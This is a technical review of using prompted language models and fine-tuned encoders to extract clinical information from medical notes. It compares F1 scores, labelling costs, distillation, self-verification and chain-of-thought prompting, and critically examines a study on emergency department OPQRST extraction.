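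For a generative model the loss is $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$, where the $y_i$ are the tokens of the correct answer written out as text. Training with this loss needs no new weights, because the answer consists of ordinary words the model has already seen many times.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Hu and colleagues, who compared LLaMA with BERT, used a cheaper method called LoRA. It leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ alone and trains a small correction to it:

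$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. They also stored the original weights at low precision, and the two methods together let them train a 70-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

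### What an example in the prompt teaches

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach GPT-3 some medicine by giving it examples with wrong answers. The task was to find what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a note said it was worrisome that "her CEA is up" (CEA is a tumour marker in the blood) and that the team would keep watching "that". The right answer is "her CEA", but the wrong version gave "progression of disease". GPT-3 then had to find what "This" meant in a different note, about a patient with MS, and it gave the same correct answer with either version of the example.

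On 100 test snippets, GPT-3's precision (the share of its words that belonged to the right answer) was 0.58 with no example, 0.77 with a correct example and 0.78 with a wrong one. Its recall (the share of the right answer's words that it produced) stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. Without an example, GPT-3 tended to paraphrase or comment, as when it called a sentence unclear "but it seems to be referring to the Rebif regimen". Even a wrong example showed GPT-3 that the answer should be a phrase copied from earlier in the note.

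Examples also show which labels exist. In another task, GPT-3 had to list each drug as active, discontinued or neither, where "neither" covered allergies and drugs the doctor had only proposed. Agrawal and colleagues scored the status labels with accuracy and macro F1, the plain average of the three labels' F1 scores.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| One example | 0.89 | 0.62 |
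| One example that shows all three labels | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The same, with the labels shuffled | 0.88 | 0.66 |

When the example contained no "neither" drug, GPT-3 rarely used that label, and macro F1 fell below the score with no example. Including all three labels fixed this, even when they were attached to the wrong drugs. Macro F1 was 0.05 higher with correct labels than with shuffled ones, but results varied by about 0.03 depending on the example, so this is only weak evidence that matching labels to the right drugs helped.

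For GPT-3, then, the examples conveyed the format and the set of labels much more than any medical knowledge. Later work partly supports this. *Entity Decomposition with Filtering* (Averly and Ning, 2025) studied models fine-tuned on thousands of entity types so that a user can ask for any type by name. One such model, UniversalNER, found medications with an F1 of 0.86 but treatments with an F1 of only 0.54, although the two scores come from different sets of notes. Many of the treatments it missed were drugs, which it found when the request said "medication". The model could recognize drugs but lacked the annotators' rule that a drug counts as a treatment.

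Averly and Ning then asked for each kind of treatment separately and pooled the answers. This lowered F1 from 0.54 to 0.44, because the pool included procedures such as endoscopy, which is often used for diagnosis rather than treatment. Adding a second model to remove such items raised F1 to 0.60. But averaged over ten entity types, the whole method raised F1 by only 0.025, to 0.44. A version of UniversalNER trained on labelled data from the same collections averaged 0.59, so better names and definitions provided only a small part of the benefit of labels.

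*Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier project with the same lead author as the LLaMA comparison, provides evidence against the format-only view. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 163 synthetic discharge summaries with labels for problems, treatments and tests, and on 91 reports of possible vaccine side effects with labels that separate adverse events of the nervous system from other adverse events. It examined what five labelled examples would add to prompts that already contained definitions and annotation rules.

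On the discharge summaries, the examples raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.526 to 0.593 with exact matching, but only from 0.838 to 0.861 with overlap matching. This suggests that GPT-4 mostly learned where the annotators put the boundaries. On the vaccine reports, the overlap score rose more, from 0.686 to 0.736, because GPT-4 found more of the entities (recall went from 0.65 to 0.77). For GPT-3.5, recall on these reports doubled from 0.31 to 0.63. A wrong boundary doesn't count against overlap recall, so here the examples must have helped the models decide what to mark. Hu and colleagues didn't try wrong examples, so any text in the right format might have prompted the models to mark more.

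I would expect both effects from examples that convey the annotators' conventions, including what to mark and how to write it. Where those conventions match ordinary usage, as with drug names, a strong model has little left to learn from the examples.

### Prompted models against trained encoders

The clearest result in favour of prompting comes from the comparison in which the fine-tuned model had the fewest labels. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-3 one example containing seven entities and asked it to extract drugs and their details. They compared it with PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, which they fine-tuned on ten notes with 154 drug mentions. GPT-3 was slightly better on drug names (F1 of 0.75 against 0.73) and much better on how often the patient takes the drug (0.87 against 0.41). It was slightly worse on the duration and the reason, where both systems scored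 0.30 or less and human annotators also disagree a lot. The ten training notes came from a different source than the test snippets, which put PubMedBERT at a disadvantage unrelated to the number of labels.

With several hundred labels from the right source, the encoder outperforms the generative model. Hu and colleagues trained BioClinicalBERT on the 807 labelled entities in their training set of discharge summaries. It scored 0.785 with exact matching, against 0.593 for GPT-4 with the full prompt and five examples. GPT-4 did only about as well as a conditional random field (0.584), a type of statistical tagger that predates BERT. The gap was smaller with overlap matching, where BioClinicalBERT scored 0.901 and GPT-4 scored 0.861. Some of GPT-4's errors were sensible readings of the note. It often marked "a blood sugar level of 40" as a medical problem, for example, which the guideline didn't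 allow.

| Test | Labels for the encoder | Encoder F1 | Prompted model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names, Agrawal and colleagues | 10 notes from another source | 0.73 | 0.75 (GPT-3, 1 example) |
| Discharge summaries, Hu and colleagues | 807 entities | 0.785 | 0.593 (GPT-4, 5 examples) |
| Vaccine reports, Hu and colleagues | 1,193 entities | 0.668 | 0.542 (GPT-4, 5 examples) |
| Treatment words in trial abstracts, Agrawal and colleagues | 4,800 abstracts | 0.69 | 0.61 (GPT-3, no examples) |

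By contrast, in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025), GPT-4o scored 0.83 on patient forum posts about two drugs, using a short prompt and a few small examples. It scored 0.87 after fine-tuning on 100 examples, a number chosen partly to fit a $20 budget. Three encoders trained on at least 800 posts scored only 0.60 to 0.64.

Those encoder scores look too low for a fair test. Baroian didn't tune the encoders' training settings, and cites an earlier system that scored 0.867 on side effects, the most common entity type. GPT-4o with a prompt scored 0.875 on that type, so it probably did match a good trained system on informal patient language, but its huge lead over the encoders is probably an artefact. Baroian also found that a longer prompt with detailed instructions and five full examples did worse than the short one (0.79 against 0.83).

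The review *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, which covers studies from 2022 to 2025, states that specialised encoders consistently beat general language models when exact boundaries and high recall matter. This matches the table, but most models from those years were weaker than current ones.

### The learning curve

A trained model's score rises steeply with the first labels and then flattens. A prompted model starts high but gains little from each further example, so the trained model eventually overtakes it. For prompted models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation, this seems to happen somewhere between ten training notes from a different source than the target notes and about 800 labelled entities from the same source.

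The most detailed measurement of the trained curve comes from conflict-of-interest statements in medical journals, not clinical notes. Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, labelled people and organisations in 490 of these statements and set aside 147 for testing. They fine-tuned four models on 2,500 random training sets of 1 to 200 statements drawn from the rest. They then fitted two straight lines to the results and estimated from the data the threshold where the lines meet.

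The gains from labelling more sentences flattened at 439 to 527 sentences, depending on the model. At 10 to 30 seconds per sentence, an expert could label 450 sentences in about one to four hours. The best encoder reached an F1 of 0.96, while GPT-2, the largest of the four models, never got above 0.72. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so its representation of a word can't reflect the words after it, which is a serious handicap in tagging.

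Clinical notes probably need more labels than this. People and organisations appear constantly in the text language models are trained on, and Majdik and colleagues warn that symptoms or chemicals may need larger samples. They also found that performance dropped when the training sentences contained more entities than typical sentences do. A team that labels only the sentences with the most entities may therefore get a worse model than one that labels sentences at random.

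The number of labels needed also grows with the number of categories. *SNO-PI* (2026) links phrases in notes to SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical concepts. The public training set has about 75,000 labels on 272 notes, but they cover only 6,595 of the roughly 219,000 eligible concepts, or 3%. A tagger with one list of weights per category couldn't learn the other 97% from these labels. *SNO-PI* first trains models on the synonyms and hierarchy in SNOMED CT itself, so that they learn concepts that no annotator has labelled.

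Large category sets are hard for prompting too. In a 2026 test on Han and colleagues' Japanese case reports, which have 113 entity types, zero-shot models scored less than half as high as fine-tuned encoders. Trained models therefore still have an advantage on some tasks.

Prompting without labels also requires a large model. *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning* (2024) prompted small German encoders to sort passages of clinical text by section. The two public models got 7% and 28% right with no labels, and both exceeded 96% with the full training set.

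### Labels from another hospital

A team with few labels of its own can borrow someone else's. How much this helps depends on the type of model, and Hu and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA with BERT gives the best view of it. They pooled labelled notes from three sources for training and tested on those sources plus a fourth, i2b2, that contributed no training notes. These are the exact-match F1 scores:

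| Source of the test notes | Training notes from that source | LLaMA-3 70B | LLaMA-3 8B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.921 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.833 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.810 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.852 | 0.798 |

LLaMA's lead was larger on sources that contributed fewer notes, growing from 0.011 to 0.074 for the 70B model. These results don't isolate the effect of training size, since every model was trained on all 1,413 notes and some sources may be harder than others. But the 70B model also beat BERT when Hu and colleagues trained both on the MTSamples notes alone or the MIMIC notes alone.

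On the UT Physicians notes, LLaMA-3 70B took about 60 seconds per note on two GPUs, against 3 seconds for BERT on one. Processing a million notes on those setups would take almost two years with LLaMA and about five weeks with BERT. The 8B model took about 12 seconds per note and kept most of the larger model's gain on unfamiliar notes. It also needed less GPU time to train than BERT (39 hours against 97), because it made 2 passes through the data instead of 20. For a hospital with one GPU, the 8B model looks like the better choice.

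Encoders can lose even more when the notes come from another country. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned four encoders on American notes and tested them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. F1 was at least 15% lower than on the American test sets. Six clinical experts then labelled 200 local notes, and fine-tuning on 80% of these raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%. GPT-3.5, with no local training, did better on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones. Prompting is therefore an attractive starting point in a new hospital, although this result doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 beat the locally trained encoders.

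Translation is another way to reuse labels. *CardioLM* (2026) extended a set of Spanish heart-disease case reports to seven languages, with more than 400,000 annotations checked by clinicians. A general multilingual encoder trained on all seven languages beat the best single-language model by up to 0.13 in F1. The data are published case reports, not hospital notes, and *CardioLM* calls for testing on real records.

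### No training labels, on real notes

Several groups have tested simply asking a language model about a hospital's notes. Of these, Mukherjee and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested the most models. They asked 46 models whether each of 380 patients had each of 29 conditions, using a separate prompt for each question, and collected more than 500,000 answers.

Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, at 0.725, followed by Qwen 2 72B at 0.724 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.722. These differences are meaningless because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.02. A system that always answers yes would score about 0.26 on these notes, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model did always answer yes. The study came out in November 2026, but nearly all of its models date from 2024 or earlier, so it gives a poor idea of what current models can do.

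Mukherjee and colleagues excluded refusals and unreadable answers, about 4% of the total, from the score. This hardly affects the leading models, but Qwen 1 14B failed to give a usable answer 65% of the time, and its F1 falls from 0.587 to 0.054 if those failures count as errors.

Scores also varied widely between conditions. The GPT and Claude models scored about 0.93 on hypertension and about 0.77 on drug abuse. The answer key may account for some of the shortfall. A medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's. A senior radiologist checked samples, but nobody measured how often two readers would agree. Some categories are also vague. The key marks 59% of the Boston patients as having "other neurologic disorders", and a model would struggle to reproduce those labels from the category name alone.

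The Calgary leaderboard covers far more patients but reports its results more briefly. Martin and colleagues compared open models with the chart review of 10,659 adults. Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the recorded conditions, but only 40% of its positive answers were right. Llama-3-70B found 96%, and 70% of its positive answers were right. The mid-sized phi 4 found 81%, and 77% of its positive answers were right. In both studies, the smaller models' mistakes came mostly from answering yes too often.

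Scores are much higher in a narrower setting. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on ten yes-or-no questions about 100 patients at a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 0.96 and an accuracy of 97.5%, compared with an average of 96.2% for three specialists. The answer key was the specialists' own consensus, which should have raised their scores.

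GPT-4o scored 0.93 at Stanford but 0.71 at the NIH, so better models don't explain the gap between the two studies. One likely reason is the prompts. Chen and colleagues found that simple questions did poorly, so a physician wrote rules for each one. For instance, a prescription for nintedanib, a drug for lung scarring, counts as evidence of the disease, and a visit to the emergency room doesn't count as a hospitalization. The questions in that study were also narrower, and specialists wrote the answer key, so the rules don't explain the whole gap.

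Some questions stayed hard even with rules. Accuracy was mostly 80% to 90% on whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse. The models often erred because the notes contradicted themselves, as when a doctor recorded more coughing in the history and then wrote "clinically stable" in the assessment. Asking the model to choose among seven types of lung disease, instead of answering yes or no, lowered accuracy to 91% for gpt-oss-120b and 88% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

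Newer models sometimes scored lower than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, compared with 95.5% for its predecessor, and in the NIH study Qwen 2.5 72B scored below Qwen 2 72B. A hospital should therefore test a new model on its own notes before switching to it.

### Training a small model on a large model's answers

Distillation combines the two approaches. A large model is prompted to label many notes, and a small model then trains on those labels. The small model is cheaper to run and can run inside the hospital.

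Agrawal and colleagues tried this on abbreviations such as "PT", which can mean "physical therapy" or "prothrombin time". Given no examples, GPT-3 expanded 41 abbreviations in 18,164 snippets from a public collection with an accuracy of 0.86. They then fine-tuned PubMedBERT on GPT-3's answers, and it reached 0.90 on the same collection. Macro F1 is more informative here, because always choosing the most common meaning would give an accuracy of 0.79. It rose from 0.69 with GPT-3 to 0.76 with PubMedBERT.

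A small model distilled from GPT-3 can outperform it because distillation removes scattered errors. If GPT-3 occasionally gets an abbreviation wrong, in no consistent way, the small model mostly learns the correct pattern that most of the answers share. But if GPT-3 makes the same mistake every time because it misunderstands the task, the small model learns the mistake too.

Agrawal and colleagues couldn't send MIMIC notes to OpenAI, so they couldn't use GPT-3 on them, but they could run the small model, PubMedBERT, themselves. It scored 0.78 on those notes, against 0.74 for a model pretrained on millions of MIMIC notes.

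A few expert labels improve the method. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, Llama 2 labelled notes to train a BERT model, which was then trained further on a small number of expert-labelled notes. With ten or fewer expert-labelled notes, this improved on BERT alone by 4.7% to 47.9%. With 50, it came within 2.2% to 6.1% of a BERT model trained on the full training set. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the few expert-labelled notes before it labelled the rest worked better than using the newer and larger Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning.

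### Labels that the count leaves out

A claim that a system needs "no labels" or "five examples" usually refers only to the final prompt, and developers often use many more labels to write that prompt. Agrawal and colleagues used only five labelled examples per task to develop their prompts. Chen and colleagues revised their rules three to five times on ten labelled notes until GPT-4o got every answer right, so 100 labelled answers shaped prompts that contain no examples.

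Hu and colleagues went furthest, looking for GPT's common errors on the training set and writing rules against them, such as one telling the model not to mark consultations as tests. Their five-example prompt therefore drew on the same labelled notes that trained BioClinicalBERT. Comparing the two is still useful, but it doesn't show how learning from five labelled examples compares with learning from 807.

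Models can also learn from labels in their training data. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the training data for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 they used for most of their results, included up to 1,000 extraction examples. The MIMIC notes in the NIH study are available to researchers, and Mukherjee and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the models had been trained on them.

The test set usually takes the most labelling work. The NIH team needed 11,020 yes-or-no labels, and the three Stanford specialists made 3,000 judgements between them. Even that many labels can include too few cases of a rare condition to show how often a model misses it. GPT and Claude found all 12 HIV cases in the NIH notes, but a model that finds only 74% of cases in the long run would still find all 12 about once in 40 tries.

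The number of true cases needed follows from the usual formula for a proportion. To measure a recall $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

true cases. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138 cases. If 5% of patients have the condition, a random sample has to contain nearly 2,800 notes. Choosing notes that are likely to mention the condition would cut the work, but it would also make precision look better than it is, because a sample with more true cases leaves fewer chances for false positives.

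## What did asking for reasoning steps achieve in emergency department notes?

In September 2025 Luo and colleagues claimed all three benefits of generative extraction in one study: fewer labels, better answers through reasoning, and reasons that a doctor can read. They tested Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from 2023, on 85 samples from emergency department records. Their prompt beat five simpler ones on every item, sometimes by a wide margin. It is much harder to tell whether the reasoning caused the improvement, and nobody tested whether the reasons help a reader.

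### The checklist

OPQRST is a memory aid for questioning a patient about an acute symptom, usually pain. In *Pain is vital in resuscitation in trauma*, Saranteas, Kostroglou and colleagues (2019) recommend it for acute pain and expand the letters as onset, provocation or palliation, quality, region and radiation, severity, and time. Luo and colleagues' main example is a note about a 73-year-old man with chest pain. They give the official answer only for onset, so the other rows here come from a plain reading of the note.

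| Item | Question | Answer in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | When did it start? | About 7 or 7:30 this evening |
| Provocation | What makes it worse? | Nothing |
| Palliation | What eases it? | Nitroglycerin, somewhat |
| Quality | What does it feel like? | Not stated |
| Region | Where is it? | Chest |
| Radiation | Does it spread? | Not stated |
| Severity | How bad is it? | Moderate |
| Time | How has it changed? | Off and on, getting worse |

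The study scored the first seven items separately and left out time, without explaining why.

All the items describe the chief complaint, the problem that brought the patient in, so a system has to work out which symptom each phrase belongs to. The man with chest pain also had mild shortness of breath. If the note had said that his breathing trouble began last week, "last week" would be the wrong answer for onset, because his chief complaint was the chest pain.

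### What the prompt replaced

Luo and colleagues describe earlier work on this task as sequence labelling, and they object that it needs too many labels and gives no reasons. The work they cite is their own 2023 project with Ji, *Towards Accurate and Clinically Meaningful Summarization of Electronic Health Record Notes*, which used sentence classification instead. They fine-tuned an encoder, Bio_ClinicalBERT, to decide whether each sentence of a patient's history mentioned any OPQRST information. It could pick out the sentence about when the man's pain began, but it couldn't return the phrase "about 7 or 7:30 this evening". The group was short of labels rather than notes, since it had 93,258 de-identified emergency records from UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system.

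The older system gives no baseline for comparison, because the best F1 that Luo, Ji and colleagues report in their abstract, 46.4 out of 100, is for the finished summaries. The 2025 OPQRST study didn't train a tagger on the new labels either, so it can't show whether generation does better with so few labels. It may well do better, since GPT-3 with one example roughly matched an encoder trained on ten notes in Agrawal and colleagues' test of drug names.

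### Building the prompt

The first version of the prompt asked what the chief complaint was and when it started. Llama 2's answers were too wordy. On a physician's advice, the group added phrases that a doctor might look for when skimming a note, such as "complains of" for the chief complaint and "several days ago" for onset. They then gave a language model the task definition and asked it to refine the steps. The steps it generated started from the "verb tense" that signals the chief complaint.

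That origin matters because Luo and colleagues present the steps as an imitation of a physician's thinking. Finding the complaint before its details sounds like what a doctor does, but doctors probably don't look for a verb tense.

The finished prompt has six parts:

1. A definition of the task, which tells the model to find the chief complaint before the item.
2. Definitions of "chief complaint" and of the item.
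3. Cue phrases for both.
4. The reasoning steps, including a self-verification step.
5. Three worked examples: a note with a chief complaint and an onset, a note with only a chief complaint, and a fragment with neither.
6. An instruction to put an @ sign before and after the final answer.

For onset there are four reasoning steps. In the chest pain example, the prompt fills them in like this:

| Step | Answer |
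|---|---|
| 1. Find the "verb tense" that signals the chief complaint | comes in for evaluation of chest pain |
| 2. Name the main problem | chest pain |
| 3. Find the words that say when it began | chest pain started about 7 or 7:30 this evening |
| 4. Write the answer between @ signs | @about 7 or 7:30 this evening@ |

These answers are part of the prompt, for Llama 2 to imitate, not output from a test note. The answer to step 1 isn't a verb tense, so the example probably teaches the model more than the wording of the step does. In the second example, a woman has chest tightness, but the note doesn't mention when it began. The answer to step 3 is "not provided" and the final answer is blank, which shows the model that it doesn't have to find something in every note.

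The @ signs let a simple program separate the answer from the reasoning around it. Luo and colleagues took the idea from *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3 copy out the whole sentence with marks around each entity, as in "@@Columbus## is a city". Those marks show where the entity is in the source. The OPQRST prompt's @ signs mark the answer only in the output, so a program that needs the exact span still has to search the note.

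Luo and colleagues tried self-verification last. They had noticed that Llama 2 "outputs the correct reasoning during inference but falters at the end", so they prompted it to go through its reasoning again before deciding.

### The scores

One physician labelled all the samples, copying the note's wording, including spelling mistakes, and leaving the answer blank where an item was missing. Nobody measured how often a second physician would have agreed. If a note had two phrases for the same item, it appeared in the test set twice, with a different right answer each time. A system that gives the same single phrase both times can match only one of the answers. This may partly explain why quality scored lowest, since patients often use several words to describe a pain.

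The group scored the answers with a judge model, apparently Llama 2 again. Its agreement with a human's scoring ranged from a kappa of 0.75 for quality to 0.95 for severity, and it agreed with the human more closely than BERTScore did on six of the seven items. The judge gave slightly lower scores than the human on every item, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. But the paper reports human F1 scores only for the six-part prompt, so it is unknown how accurately the judge scored answers to the simpler prompts.

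Luo and colleagues adapted the simpler prompts from *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2023). A prefix prompt is a one-line instruction, a cloze prompt is a sentence with a blank to fill, and an anticipatory prompt has an explanation of the item before the request for it. A heuristic prompt lists rules to follow, and a chain-of-thought prompt includes one worked example with a reason.

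| Item | Labelled phrases | Best of prefix, cloze and anticipatory | Chain of thought | Heuristic | Six-part prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 63 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.944 |
| Provocation | 35 | 0.247 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Palliation | 20 | 0.470 | 0.695 | 0.850 | 0.941 |
| Quality | 53 | 0.400 | 0.163 | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Region | 49 | 0.464 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.736 |
| Radiation | 42 | 0.517 | 0.409 | 0.680 | 0.889 |
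| Severity | 16 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 0.478 | 0.838 |

The six-part prompt beats the best simple prompt by 0.2 or more on onset, radiation and severity, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 on the other four items. For region, the gap is only three or four phrases. The six-part prompt's lead on all seven items is some evidence that it works better, although the seven tests aren't independent because they use the same notes.

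The severity score is very uncertain because there are so few cases. If the system had got 13 of 16 phrases right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 93%. Llama 2 also ran at a temperature of 1.0, at which the same prompt can give different answers each time, and the study reports no repeated runs.

The group describes no separate notes for developing the prompt. They added each part after "extensive prompting", chose some of the sampling settings by looking at outputs, and introduced self-verification after seeing Llama 2 make mistakes. If they saw those mistakes on the 85 test samples, the final scores are too high. The simpler prompts apparently got no such tuning, which would widen the gap between their scores and those of the full prompt.

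### Did the reasoning help?

The worked example in the chain-of-thought baseline gives the answer first ("7 or 7:30 this evening"), followed by a note in parentheses that this is when the pain started. A model that imitates the example writes its answer before its reason, so the reason can't influence the answer. But Luo and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results to its reasoning being too simple.

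This order comes from Sivarajkumar and colleagues, who also give the answer first in most of their chain-of-thought examples. In one, the answer is that "this" refers to the drug Zosyn, followed by the reason that Zosyn is the most recent noun. Their example for drug doses contains no reasoning. They found that GPT-3.5 resolved 94% of pronouns correctly with the chain-of-thought prompt and 78% with the prefix prompt, but the gain may come from having an example, which the prefix prompt lacked.

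In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), models solving arithmetic word problems did about as well when they wrote their reasoning after the answer as when they wrote none. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) later asked models of 8 to 24 billion parameters to answer and then justify the answer, summarize it, or state their confidence in it. Asking for a justification gave the best results of the three. That request is in the prompt, so it can affect the answer even though the model writes the justification afterward. An answer-first prompt can therefore be useful, but it doesn't test whether reasoning before the answer helps.

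The heuristic baseline is more informative, because for onset it uses the same four steps as the six-part prompt, written as bare rules. It did best among the simple prompts on five of the seven items, which Luo and colleagues take as support for reasoning steps, but it did worst of all on onset.

Onset is also the only item for which they tested the parts of their own prompt separately. In one variant they removed the reasoning steps, and in another they kept the steps but removed self-verification. The scores in their table don't match the scores in their text:

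| Prompt for onset | F1 in the table | F1 in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Without reasoning steps | 0.84 | About 0.79 |
| With steps, without self-verification | 0.769 | 0.86 |

The 0.79 follows from the text's statement that adding the steps improved the score by 7%. If the table is right, the steps alone made the answers worse, and only the self-verification made up for it. If the text is right, the steps and the check each helped by 0.07 or 0.08. The text is probably closer to the truth, because swapping the table's last two rows gives a difference of 0.071 between them, which fits the 7%, and leaves only a small mismatch between 0.84 and 0.86. Even so, a gain of 0.07 on 63 phrases is four or five phrases, which could easily be chance in a single run.

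The prompt without reasoning steps also defines onset differently, as the start of "a symptom, sign, or medical condition", and never mentions the chief complaint. The answer key counts only the chief complaint, so Llama 2 could follow this prompt correctly and still get the answer wrong. Some of the improvement credited to reasoning may come from a better definition. A cleaner test would remove only the written steps and keep the definitions, cue phrases and example notes identical.

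The comparison may also understate the benefit of asking for reasoning steps, because the shorter prompt didn't tell Llama 2 not to reason, and it may have done so before answering. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in 16 of 20 published comparisons. It also found that 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. The three worked examples here gave only answers, which should have discouraged Llama 2 from reasoning first.

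Even if the onset scores are accurate, most of the improvement came from parts of the prompt other than the reasoning steps. The one-line instruction scored 0.424 and the full prompt scored 0.944. A prompt with a definition, cue phrases and three examples but no reasoning steps scored between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on which of the conflicting figures is right. That is two-thirds to four-fifths of the full improvement. It also fits the earlier evidence that examples mostly teach a model the annotators' conventions.

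The study does support the narrower claim that a team with no training labels and one GPU can get useful OPQRST phrases from a 13-billion-parameter model by writing a detailed prompt with definitions, cue phrases and examples, including some where the answer is blank. For Llama 2, this kind of prompt worked much better than a one-line request. Current models follow short instructions better, so the gap might be smaller today.

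### Asking a model to check itself

Luo and colleagues credit self-verification with a gain of 0.08 in F1 and say it greatly reduces invented answers. Other studies mostly ran the check as a separate request. In GPT-NER, for example, GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location in the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". Wang and colleagues then showed GPT-3 each extracted entity again and asked whether the entity was a location, yes or no.

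Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, built a longer version for clinical text. After the first extraction, they prompt the model to find anything it missed, then to quote the note in support of each item, and finally to remove items that the quotation doesn't support. In their illustration, the search for missed diagnoses adds liver fibrosis. The quotation shows that the doctors had ruled it out, so the last step deletes it.

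The steps have opposing effects on precision and recall. In tests on drug names with GPT-3.5, looking for missed items raised recall from 0.928 to 0.946 but cut precision from 0.929 to 0.881. The full sequence raised precision to 0.942 and returned recall to its starting value. Across three OpenAI models and five tasks, F1 rose by 0.056 on average, but each note required several calls to the model.

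Gero and colleagues also put all the steps into a single prompt, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues did, and the benefit disappeared. With GPT-3.5, F1 on drug names was 0.913 with the combined prompt and 0.929 with plain extraction. With ChatGPT, it was 0.758 with the combined prompt and 0.892 with plain extraction. Only GPT-4 on trial arms did as well with the combined prompt as with plain extraction.

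A likely reason is that a separate request gives the model a finished answer to evaluate, while in a combined prompt it can skip the check or just agree with its earlier output. Luo and colleagues may have avoided some of this by making the check one of the numbered steps, but their gain comes from one item, one model and one run. The evidence from Gero and colleagues is stronger, so it is probably better to run the check as a separate call.

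### Interpretability without a measurement

Luo and colleagues say that the reasoning steps make the system more interpretable and that this transparency is crucial for clinicians' trust, but they didn't measure interpretability or trust. No clinician rated the reasoning or used it to check an answer. The physician who labelled the notes never saw it, though Luo and colleagues suggest showing it to annotators in future work.

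Each reasoning step copies a phrase from the note, so a program could easily check whether the reasoning is grounded by counting how many of the copied phrases really appear there. The study gives no such count.

It is harder to tell whether the reasoning is faithful, because the prompt dictates its form. Llama 2 writes four steps because the examples have four steps, and it could fill in the same four lines even if it found the onset in some other way. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does so by replacing the reasoning with dots or by inserting a mistake that points to the opposite answer. For the chest pain note, a researcher could change the hour in step 3 and see whether the final phrase changes too. It probably would, since the final phrase is part of step 3, but Luo and colleagues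 didn't try it.

Luo and colleagues observed that Llama 2 sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong phrase. This is the closest thing to evidence on this point, and it weakens their claim, because the written steps don't explain the wrong answer. They don't report how often this still happened after they added the self-verification step.

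## Does a reasoning trace make extraction more accurate?

Luo and colleagues' evidence for reasoning steps came from one item, one 2023 model and one run. Larger tests have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers use "reasoning" to mean different things.

There are three ways to get a model to reason before it extracts the onset of the chest pain in the example note. A developer can add "think step by step" to the prompt and let the model choose the steps. An expert can write the steps, as Luo and colleagues did when they told Llama 2 to find the chief complaint before its onset. Or a company can train the model to write a long trace before any answer, which makes it a reasoning model. On clinical text, adding "think step by step" usually makes answers slightly worse. Trained reasoning usually helps a model that has no labelled examples, but much of that benefit disappears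 once the model has a few.

### Telling 95 models to think step by step

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a generic request for step-by-step reasoning. They tested 95 models of up to 671 billion parameters on 87 tasks in nine languages, built from health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task with two prompts. One asked for only the answer in a fixed format and allowed no explanation. The other told the model to "solve it in a step-by-step fashion" and to write a detailed analysis before the result. Only the final answer was scored.

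A model's overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of its accuracy on classification tasks, F1 on extraction tasks, and word overlap with a reference text on summary and question-answering tasks. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues also tested four more wordings of each prompt on four of the models, and each model lost 2 to 3 points on average.

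They also conclude that weaker models lose more, which is true only in percentages. The weakest fifth lost 9.9% of their score on average and the strongest fifth lost 5.8%. In points, the strongest fifth lost more (about 2.4, against 1.9). The weakest models' percentage loss is larger because their scores were very low to begin with.

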